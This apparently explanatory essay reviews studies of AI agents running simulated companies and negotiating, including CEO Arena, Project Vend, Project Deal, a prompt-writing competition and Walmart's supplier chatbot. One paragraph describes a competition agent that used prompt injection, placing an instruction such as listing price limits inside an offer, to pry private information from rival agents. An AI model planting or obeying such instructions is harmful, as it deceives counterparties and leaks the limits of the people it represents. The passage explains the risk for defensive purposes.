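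Most companies in *CEO Arena* lost money, whoever ran them. Of the 216 results, 145 were losses, though only 16 ended in bankruptcy. There may have been too many companies for the available customers, as with the kettle makers that all entered Brazil on the same advice.

Yan and colleagues also measured how each agent affected its rivals. Compared with the rule-based program in the same seat, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more for its own company but cost the other seven a total of $221,000. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more, and its rivals were $350,000 better off. The researchers think Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. The researchers have not shown that this caused the difference. A company choosing between the two agents might not care how they affect its rivals, since its own gain is similar.

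*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark, also called CEO-BENCH, which tests how models acting as chief executive divide money between parts of a company. In its 13 scenarios, the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give conflicting advice. The models produced plans that respected the company's limits in 11 to 13 of the 13 cases. They were worse at judging how bold to be, with average scores of 58 to 70 out of 100. Some followed one adviser and ignored the rest, or chose a cautious plan whenever the situation was unclear.

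These results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Dai and colleagues tested five models, which they call "frontier models", but most are small. Each model faced every scenario only once. The benchmark compared each plan with ranges its designers considered acceptable, and did not measure whether the plan made money. A low score for boldness therefore means that a model disagreed with the designers.

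### Why good forecasts can lead to poor management

Forecasting ability seems to help an agent run a business. Every simulated week, Chen and colleagues asked their agents to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. But Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through its best run and finished with less than a fifth of Fable 5's cash. It explored many options early on, then became passive once it had built up some savings, whereas Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the run.

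One difference from forecasting is that a manager's mistakes accumulate. If a forecaster puts two Kickstarter projects in the wrong order, she can still get the next pair right. A company that goes bankrupt in the tenth week has no eleventh. The 500 days contain about 71 weekly rounds of decisions, so if an agent has an independent 1% chance each week of making a fatal mistake, the chance that the company survives is

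0.99^71 ≈ 0.49

An agent that avoids disaster in 99% of weeks would therefore lose the company about half the time. At 99.9%, the company would survive in 93% of runs. Real mistakes are rarely independent or instantly fatal, and a good manager can repair many of them, but an agent that scores well on single decisions can still have a poor chance of lasting success.

A company can run out of money before a correct forecast comes true. Suppose the kettle company correctly predicts that its launch in Brazil will be profitable from the third year. If it has $2 million to spend and loses $250,000 a month at first, it runs out of money after eight months. Someone has to slow the launch, borrow or close a weak sales channel before then. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run of the Princeton benchmark and finished with $33,000.

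A forecast also usually assumes a fixed plan, while a manager changes the plan and the market responds. A company may know how many kettles it will sell at 40 dollars but not how many it would sell at 35, or whether a local manufacturer would match the cut. To find out, it may have to try the lower price in one city and accept a loss there. In the Princeton benchmark, the company run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when the researchers removed the competitor, which suggests that adapting to a rival is a large part of the difficulty.

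An agent may also recognise the right decision and fail to stick to it. In Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It gave Anthropic's employees a discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Later versions of the shop, with newer models and better tools, did considerably better, partly because the agent had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A rule-based program would follow a fixed procedure like this every time.

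## How well AI negotiates on someone's behalf

A negotiating agent faces requests for better terms in every round, as Claude did in Anthropic's shop, and must refuse some of them without losing the deal. In recent experiments, strong models nearly always reached agreement and left little of the possible gain unclaimed. The share that goes to the person they represent is harder to predict. Companies that use negotiating agents have mostly started with small contracts.

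### The gain from a deal

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst price at which a deal is still as good as no deal. If the kettle company could buy equally good heating elements elsewhere for 4.60 dollars each, its reservation value is 4.60. If the present supplier could fill its factory with other orders and would gain nothing by selling below 4.10, its reservation value is 4.10. Any price between these two values leaves both companies better off than they would be without a deal.

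The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates compared with no deal, here 50 cents per element. Over three years the company needs 270,000 elements, so the surplus is 135,000 dollars. At a price p, the two sides divide it as follows:

company's gain = 270,000 × (4.60 − p)

supplier's gain = 270,000 × (p − 4.10)

At a price of $4.35, each side gains $67,500. At $4.50, the company gains only $27,000 and the supplier gains the other $108,000. Haggling over price alone cannot change the total.

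Changing terms other than price can increase the two sides' joint gain. Suppose that paying each invoice a month earlier would cost the company 5,000 dollars over the whole contract but save the supplier 15,000, because the supplier borrows at a higher rate. If the company pays early in return for 3 cents off the price, it gains 3,100 dollars and the supplier gains 6,900. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. An agent that signs a deal may still have missed such a trade, conceded most of the joint gain to the other side or agreed to a price worse than its principal's reservation value.

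### What a mandate has to settle

The mandate for the heating elements capped the price at 4.40 dollars, which is below the company's reservation value. If the supplier refuses to go below 4.45, the agent walks away, and the company pays 4.60 elsewhere and misses a saving of 40,500 dollars. The lower cap's one advantage is that if the supplier discovers the agent's limit and insists on it, the company pays 4.40 instead of 4.60.

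A cap also gives the agent no way to compare a cheap offer with a reliable one. Suppose the company values each extra percentage point of punctual deliveries, above 90%, at 3,000 dollars over the contract. With t as the percentage that arrive on time, an offer is worth

V = 270,000 × (4.60 − p) + 3,000 × (t − 90)

An agent instructed to get the lowest price would choose an offer of 4.35 dollars with 90% of deliveries on time, worth 67,500 dollars to the buyer, over one of 4.40 dollars with 96% on time, worth 72,000 dollars. Chain Store Age reports that analysts at Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers for large companies, start each project by mapping a "value function" that weighs terms like these against each other. The agent's mandate should include such a function and state what the agent may disclose.

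Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition to find out which instructions work. Entrants wrote prompts for agents that all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. The agents bargained over the price of a used chair, the several terms of a tenancy, and the several terms of a job offer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report final totals of 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations.

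Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. In negotiations over several terms, they also earned more on average because they reached agreement so often. Among completed deals, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more. For example, a friendly agent that closes a deal in 90% of negotiations at an average gain of 40,000 dollars earns 36,000 per negotiation, while a tough one that closes 60% at 50,000 earns 30,000. Entrants chose their agents' styles, so the friendly prompts may also have been better in other ways.

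One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a message so that the model reading it will follow them. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the agent used this method to try to get private information from its counterparts. For example, a supplier's agent might write in the middle of an offer that all parties must now list their price limits. A purchasing manager would dismiss this instruction, but a language model may follow it. The competition's agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and newer ones may resist better. It would still be safer to keep the company's true limit out of the prompt and have separate software check each proposed contract against it.

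Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Outcomes varied at least as much as in negotiations between people, even though everybody used the same kind of agent. The writers' personality and gender helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about either. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". According to notes on a talk about the experiment, people traded cars, and weak prompts set strict limits such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones contained a rich set of instructions. Two purchasing managers with the same software and the same goals could therefore pay different prices for heating elements.

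### Trading chips with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment to test how much a person should intervene once an AI agent can negotiate. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer randomly picked one of them to trade with. Each game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they gained.

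Each group played three games in random order: one with an Advisor, one with a Coach that commented on players' own drafts, and one with a Delegate that took over a player's turn on request. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the AI on any turn. The researchers knew every chip's value, so they could express each group's surplus as a share of the highest possible. An earlier experiment, in which 216 people played without AI, gave a baseline of 53.7%.

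| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus from the baseline, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades proposed by hand | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Many who chose the Advisor said they liked to keep control, yet only access to the Delegate raised group surplus by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.033). Even this result is fragile, because testing three modes raises the chance that one will look effective by luck. When the researchers corrected for this, p rose to 0.10. The estimated gain may also be somewhat high, since it would put Delegate groups at about 62% of the possible surplus, above the 59.5% that the agents reached in simulated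 games without people.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter" that removed good proposals in the other two modes. People could filter out proposals by not asking for help, and even in Advisor games they used AI for only 55% of their offers. They changed 29% of the offers they got from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30% revised an offer after the Coach's feedback. When the Coach commented on whether to accept someone else's offer, people kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the Coach had recommended the opposite. On their own, people tend to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one, and so miss some of the gain.

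The filter was real, but it may not explain why the Delegate did better. People made about half of their offers by hand in Delegate games too. Accepted trades that came from the Advisor were almost as valuable as the Delegate's and about as numerous. The larger difference was in the offers people made by hand, which were much better in Delegate games. If these had been no better than in Advisor games, the gap in average gain per trade between the two modes would have shrunk by about nine-tenths. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's bold proposals improved the rest of the trading in those games. Another explanation is that good bargainers chose to make their own offers when the only alternative was to hand over the turn entirely.

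The evidence that delegating helped the individual is weaker still. Access to the Delegate raised a player's own surplus by 2.8 points (p = 0.067), which is simply the group's 8.4 points divided by three and so is not separate evidence. About 65% of the players used the Delegate for at least one offer, so the researchers divided the gain by that share:

2.8 / 0.646 ≈ 4.3 points

This calculation assigns the whole benefit to players who delegated. But players who never delegated could also receive better offers, and in these games they earned slightly more on average than players who did delegate. A company pays for an agent to increase its own gain, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that the agent would do so.

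The game also favoured delegation. The AI took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice but did not matter once they had delegated. Players did not know which offers came from AI, so they could not distrust them for that reason. Most importantly, players could not talk or meet again after the session. An even swap wastes surplus in a nine-turn game, but between a company and its supplier it may build trust that helps in later deals. The experiment is good evidence that people discard useful proposals when the value of a deal is a known number, but the purchasing manager may change an offer for reasons that a chip game could not record.

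### When both sides use models

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which language models played both sides. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, but the seller does not. They alternate offers on the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

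In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus.

| Models | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Agreements that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Perfectly rational bargainers would have needed only 1.25 rounds on average. One reason for the delay was that sellers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. To measure what delay costs, the researchers multiplied each side's profit by a discount factor δ for every round after the first:

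value of a deal in round n = δⁿ⁻¹ × profit

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a profit of 1,000 dollars is worth 810 in the third round, and with a factor of 0.7 it is worth 490. At these discount factors, delay and poor terms together cost the models about a third of the possible surplus, but that figure depends on the factors chosen. Two agents can exchange an offer in seconds, so two extra rounds would cost a real company almost nothing unless a person had to approve each offer.

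The loss-making contracts are more worrying, because the prompts told the agents to reject them and the law may hold a company to what its agent signs. Most of these losses fell on buyers who overestimated their revenue. For example, a buyer that expects to sell 40 units might agree to pay 2,700 dollars for 60, because 45 dollars per unit is well below the resale price. But the buyer would take in only about 2,400 dollars, because 20 units would probably remain unsold. The failures were concentrated in two older models that do not reason step by step before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 2.9%. Whichever model a company uses, a short program that calculates expected profit before signing could catch most such contracts.

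The choice of AI vendor affected how the surplus was divided more than how large it was. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then matched the three companies' flagship models against each other. Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller. On those averages, a supplier bargaining over the heating-element contract's surplus of 135,000 dollars would get about 28,000 dollars more with Gemini than with Qwen.

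The models' opening offers may explain their results. Gemini began by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus, whereas Qwen as a seller tended to respond by asking for its costs plus a margin. The researchers do not know what in the models' training produced these habits, and a new version could behave differently. A company would need to test its agent against the models its suppliers are likely to use, because neither a general ranking nor a model's results against itself can predict how well it will do against them.

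The prompt also shifted the division through the patience it assigned to each agent. In a well-known model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns to make offers and know each other's discount factors. The side that goes first receives the share

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. If both are 0.9, it gets 53%. If its own falls to 0.4, it gets 16%, because the other side can afford to wait and it cannot. The language models moved in the same direction but less far. Buyers received 71% when they were the patient side and 40% when the seller was. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's main factors explained, but those factors explained only about 15% of the total.

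A company can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, so it could try to gain by making the agent more patient than the company itself. This worked for some models, but others did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient than the company they represented. In the experiment, each agent was told how patient the other was. A real supplier would not know what the prompt contains and would have no reason to believe the agent if it claimed to be in no hurry.

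*LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with people and, unlike some other studies, did not find that better models negotiated better. People adapted to their bargaining power and worked out what the other side wanted, while the models fixed on one extreme of the possible price range regardless of the situation. Liang and Xu's agents had less to work out, since the prompt gave them nearly all the relevant figures.

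### A disadvantage nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received 100 dollars to spend. Their agents then posted items and haggled in an office chat channel without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste correctly but had not been told that he owned that snowboard.

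The researchers ran the market four times, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, they secretly gave each person a 50% chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. This is understandable, because someone who sees only one deal has little to compare it with. If the purchasing manager's agent returns with a price of 4.40 dollars, she knows she would have paid 4.60 elsewhere,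 but not that the supplier would have accepted 4.10. Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent bargained. A better test would be to assign similar contracts to different agents at random and compare the prices.

The employees' instructions made little difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about 6 dollars more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interview with Claude. This seems to contradict Imas and colleagues, but people in their experiment wrote the instructions themselves. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in a similar way, which may have evened out differences in skill. Project Deal's participants were also volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

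### Walmart's small suppliers

Walmart has the best-known record of automated negotiation with suppliers. It started with low-volume suppliers that its buyers had little time for, and with goods and services for its own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted by ProcureCon, a conference organiser, a chatbot from Pactum reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers that Walmart invited to the pilot, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay.

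By April 2023, the agreement rate had risen to about 68% and the average saving to 3%, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech article based on a Bloomberg report. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, and that the chatbot had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. Walmart has since extended the software to transport rates and some goods for resale.

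Maersk and Vodafone now do the same as Walmart, according to MIT Sloan (2026), and Pactum (2026) claims more than 50 large customers. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses the software at scale for payment terms and discounts, but gives no new results. No independent evaluation of the savings appears to be public, and the published figures seem to come from Walmart and Pactum. Walmart introduced the program in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its early results are weak evidence of how well today's language models negotiate.

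The savings don't show how much surplus the deals created either. On 100,000 dollars of purchases, 35 more days to pay is worth about 480 dollars to a buyer that borrows at 5% a year, but costs a small supplier that borrows at 12% about 1,150. That term alone reduces the surplus by about 670 dollars, although the supplier may get something in return, such as a longer contract. The supplier may also agree because it cannot do without Walmart's business. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation and helped run the competition, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other treats it coldly. A high agreement rate may therefore be due as much to Walmart's size as to the chatbot's skill.

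Companies have an economic reason to use AI agents on small contracts first. Suppose a buyer's two days of work on a contract cost 800 dollars and save 1.5% of the price. On a 20,000-dollar contract she would save only 300 dollars, so negotiating is not worth her time. An agent that costs 50 dollars could profitably get the same saving. On a 10-million-dollar contract, the agent would still save 750 dollars in labour, but if it got 1.5% off and the buyer could get 1.6%, the company would lose 10,000 dollars in discounts.

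For small contracts, the alternative to an AI agent is often no negotiation at all. A Procurement Magazine article on Pactum makes this argument, while accepting that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement. Small contracts are also numerous, and a mistake in one, such as an order for cardboard boxes, costs little. But the same mistake may affect many contracts. Pactum's product page *Capture savings* explains that a buyer sets the request and the limits once and the agents then negotiate with every supplier in scope, so a buyer who gets one figure wrong repeats the error in every contract.

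### What larger negotiations add

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* relays a hypothetical example in which an agent renegotiates contracts exactly as instructed and pushes a critical supplier into collapse. If an agent gets another 2% off a price of 4.35 dollars, the kettle company saves about 7,800 dollars a year. But if the supplier's failure would stop production at a cost of 100,000 dollars, the saving is not worthwhile once the lower price raises the yearly chance of failure by 8 percentage points. The agent can take this risk into account only if someone includes it in its mandate, and the purchasing manager may not be able to estimate it.

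Repeated talks also let the other side learn the agent's habits. Over several renewals, a supplier could notice that the agent always settles just before a deadline, or that it gives up half a cent for every friendly message. People have habits too, but when a company uses one agent for all its suppliers, they all face the same habits and may share what they learn.

Undisclosed interests pose a different difficulty. The heating-element supplier may need a signed contract before its bank will renew a loan, so a quick signature could be worth more to it than a higher price, but it may hide this for fear of seeming desperate. The kettle company has reason to hide how badly late deliveries hurt it, because the supplier could then charge more for punctuality. Each side has to reveal enough to find a useful exchange without revealing its reservation value. Liang and Xu's buyers had one secret,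 and the seller knew in advance the two values it could take, but in a large negotiation each side may not know what kind of secret to look for.

Multi-issue deals should suit AI in one respect, because software can compare thousands of combinations of price, payment date and delivery terms. But the company still has to state in the AI's mandate what each term is worth, and this gets harder with each new term because the value of one can depend on another. With ten terms, there are 45 pairs that might interact. For example, a penalty for late delivery is worth less if the supplier already keeps spare stock.

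Some terms come up only during negotiations. Suppose the company tells its agent to find a retailer in Brazil without promising exclusivity, and a large chain offers to pay half the launch costs if no other shop may sell the kettles for two years. An agent that follows its mandate would refuse, whereas reporting the offer to the board would give it a choice it had not considered, between a faster start and the freedom to sell elsewhere.

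## Why people withhold strategy and negotiation from AI

Companies let AI settle small contracts but seldom large ones, and on strategy their executives want it mainly as an adviser. Weak performance explains part of this caution, but the best models have beaten managers at ranking new ventures. At least six other explanations are plausible, but they are hard to separate because a decision like entering Brazil combines slow results, vague goals and high prestige. The most useful evidence therefore comes from decisions that have some of these features but not others.

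### Too few results to build a record

People usually give a colleague more authority once they have seen her do well, and they can do the same with AI only if they see enough results to judge it. Suppose AI makes the right choice 70% of the time and managers 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a company needs about 350 decisions from each. A trading firm might collect them in minutes. A company that signs 100 supplier contracts a year and splits them evenly between AI and managers needs seven years, and by then it will have replaced the AI several times. No company enters enough new countries to make this comparison for market-entry decisions.

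If sparse feedback causes the lag, delegation should depend much more on how soon and how clearly results appear than on how important the decision is. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement each of 844 work tasks needed, and occupations with routine tasks and easily verified results tended to need less. But these ratings are opinions about what agents could do in early 2025, and they don't show what companies delegated.

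Boards also hand strategy to people who have no such record. A new chief executive may never have taken a company into another country, and one earlier success would be weak evidence of her skill. The directors trust her partly because she has done related jobs and will suffer if the plan fails. Sparse feedback therefore explains why nobody can prove that AI is good at strategy, but not why people would demand more proof from AI than from an executive.

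### Goals that are hard to write down

An AI agent has to be told what to achieve, and the kettle company's directors cannot give it good instructions for Brazil while they disagree about what they want there. If this explanation is right, people will delegate even important decisions when a single number measures success, and keep minor ones when success is a matter of taste. Walmart's chatbot is consistent with this, since it began by negotiating discounts and payment terms, which are easy to measure.

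In a 2019 paper, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective than for those they consider objective. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reviews that paper and also cites research in which people resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook their unique circumstances. Directors who think their company is unlike any other may have the same fear about an AI system's plan for it.

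However, companies often give people vague goals. A board can ask an export director to grow abroad at acceptable risk and expect her to know that she must not mortgage the factory. Unwritten goals prevent delegation to AI only if board members think AI would be worse than she is at inferring what they left unsaid.

### Aversion, appreciation and control

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement even when it is more accurate than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This predicts that a single visible failure would make an organisation much less willing to delegate decisions to AI. If an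 AI system's export plan for Chile failed, the board might never ask it for a plan for Brazil, whereas an export director with the same failure might get another chance.

A general aversion to algorithms cannot explain why a company trusts a formula to make decisions about its boxes but not about its strategy. People would have to be more averse to algorithms for some tasks than for others, as Castelo's results suggest.

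Other experiments found the opposite tendency. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Across six experiments, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. They generally gave advice too little weight, however. A manager who first expects to sell 10,000 kettles, hears a forecast of 20,000 and settles on 14,000 has given the forecast a weight of 0.4, because she has moved 40% of the way towards it.

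The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. People may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but reject the algorithm after watching it fail. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Executives are probably more like the professionals, and when they consider delegating a decision they compare AI with themselves. Taking advice also leaves the choice with the person, so someone can value algorithmic advice and still refuse to delegate, which is roughly what executives report doing.

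In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they had a little control over its forecasts. Participants in three studies could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes.

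A purchasing manager might therefore accept an agent's price for heating elements more readily if she could change it by a cent. The wish for control could also explain why many players in the bargaining experiment preferred an adviser to a delegate. But if a one-cent change satisfies her, this wish may be a weak barrier to delegation, since a company could satisfy it while giving AI nearly all the real authority. The studies concerned numerical forecasts, however, and a board that must either enter Brazil or stay out can't make a similarly small adjustment.

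### Blame and career risk

A manager may keep a decision because of what a failure would do to her career, even if she thinks AI would decide better. Let q be the chance of failure and B the harm that a failure does to her. If she cares only about this harm, she keeps the decision whenever

B(AI) / B(own) > q(own) / q(AI)

Suppose a manager's own choices fail 30% of the time and an AI's fail 20% of the time. The company would do better if she delegated to the AI. But if a failed AI decision harms her twice as much as a failure of her own, her expected harm is 0.4 (20% × 2) if she delegates and 0.3 (30% × 1) if she doesn't. She therefore decides herself.

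If this account is right, managers will use AI more than they admit, and will delegate more readily once others in their industry have done so. Capgemini's survey offers some support for the first prediction, since many executives who preferred not to discuss their use of AI publicly feared for their reputation. The ratio of B(AI) to B(own) is unknown and could be below one, because a manager who can say that the system chose the supplier might escape some of the blame. Legal liability gives managers further reasons for caution, which vary by country and type of decision.

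*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows how delegation can affect a person's own sense of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

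People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. Having four or six actions rather than two made no significant difference. All participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing felt like a false choice because it could not save the drone.

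So a purchasing manager who compares two contracts may feel fully responsible for the result, while one who can only approve a finished deal may not. Managers who mainly wanted to avoid feeling responsible might welcome the second arrangement, so this feeling does not seem to be what stops them from delegating. But the experiment measured how people with no career at stake judged themselves. It cannot show how a board would judge a manager whose AI agent signed a bad contract.

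### Work that people want to keep

Strategy and large negotiations bring prestige, and many people enjoy them. Unlike with most work that companies automate, the executives who choose what to delegate would be giving away their own jobs. If status matters, executives would probably hand over their subordinates' work sooner than their own, even where AI is equally good at both. No study has tested this directly, but surveys of other workers show how much enjoyment and job security affect what people want to delegate.

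Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they regularly did. For 46% of the tasks, workers on average favoured automation, even after considering whether they enjoyed the work or might lose their jobs. Enjoying a task and fearing job loss were both weakly associated with wanting less automation (correlations of −0.28 and −0.22). Workers' wishes were also only weakly correlated with what experts thought AI could do (0.17).

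Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter or so. When workers favoured automation, their most common reason was to free up time for high-value work, which for many managers means strategy and negotiation. The tasks that needed people most, according to both workers and experts, involved a lot of communication with others, as negotiations do.

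Even so, distrust seems to matter more than attachment. About 28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work. Among them, 45% doubted that it was accurate, capable or reliable, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% were troubled by its lack of human qualities.

Wheeler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine everyday or work tasks, drawn from a set of 45, and rated how much of each they would want AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. They then estimated how these answers varied with other ratings, holding the rest constant. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting AI to do 0.47 points more, while each extra point of worry that life would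 become less fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. How much a task affected people's identity or long-term well-being had no clear association with their answers.

The gap between 0.47 and 0.08 may exaggerate the role of trust, since wanting AI to do a task may lead people to say they trust it. None of the 45 tasks was a strategic decision or a commercial negotiation. The closest were reviewing job applicants and drafting messages about pay, which are both less prestigious than buying a company.

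Wheeler and colleagues also conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant, for example, wanted to approve major changes to a health routine. But only 8.8% of the codable written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or some other control. Other participants may have assumed they would keep control, so the survey doesn't provide a good estimate of how many people insist on it.

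### Unready data and processes

An agent cannot use delivery records scattered across three systems, or follow a purchasing procedure that only the manager knows. Help Net Security's *The hardest part of agentic AI may be rebuilding the business* reports Deloitte research in which only 16% of leaders said their organisation's processes were ready for AI agents. Even among organisations that had deployed agents at scale, the share was 46%. Leaders blamed poorly documented processes, fragmented data, entrenched habits and a lack of expertise.

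These obstacles explain why companies adopt agents slowly in general, since they should slow the delegation of operational decisions too. They explain the gap between strategy and operations only if strategic decisions need more data from more departments. That is plausible for the Brazil decision because it involves production, finance and sales.

The leaders appear to see another reason for the gap. About 74% expected to redesign or rebuild at least half of their processes around agents within four years, but executives still expected strategic work to require people. Deloitte advises companies on such redesigns, so it has an interest in describing the obstacle as one consultants can remove.

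### Expecting AI to choose as people would

People who hesitate to delegate may still overestimate how well AI would represent them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied choices with no single correct answer, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine such choices for small sums. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average for an unnamed user, with a bonus for accurate predictions.

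| Choice | People's average choice | People's average prediction for AI | AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Chance of cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On every problem, the average prediction of AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what AI chose. People also projected their own tastes onto AI. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that AI would give about 3.5 tokens more. People projected their tastes onto other people to a similar degree, but predicted other people's average choices much more accurately. Experience with AI did not noticeably improve predictions of its choices.

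He and colleagues then derive what these mistakes could do to delegation. Suppose AI's choices differ from the average person's in a way that costs the kettle company B dollars, and the directors' unusual tastes add another D dollars because AI does not know about them. If the AI's deviations have no consistent direction, the true expected loss from delegating is B + D, but the directors perceive it as

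r²B + (1 − ρ)²D

where r is how fully they foresee AI's deviations and ρ is how strongly they project their own tastes onto it. Directors with accurate beliefs have r = 1 and ρ = 0. In the experiment, r was between 0.08 and 0.20 and ρ between 0.15 and 0.49.

If r = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, and B and D are each $40,000, the true loss is $80,000, but the directors expect to lose only $16,000. If they could find the right answer themselves with $50,000 of work, they would delegate, expecting to save $34,000, and end up $30,000 worse off.

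Better AI can make this mistake more expensive. Suppose D is zero and a new model lowers B from $1.5 million to $1 million. The loss directors perceive falls from $60,000 to $40,000, below the cost of doing the work themselves. They delegate for the first time and lose $1 million, even though the new model is closer to what they want than the old one.

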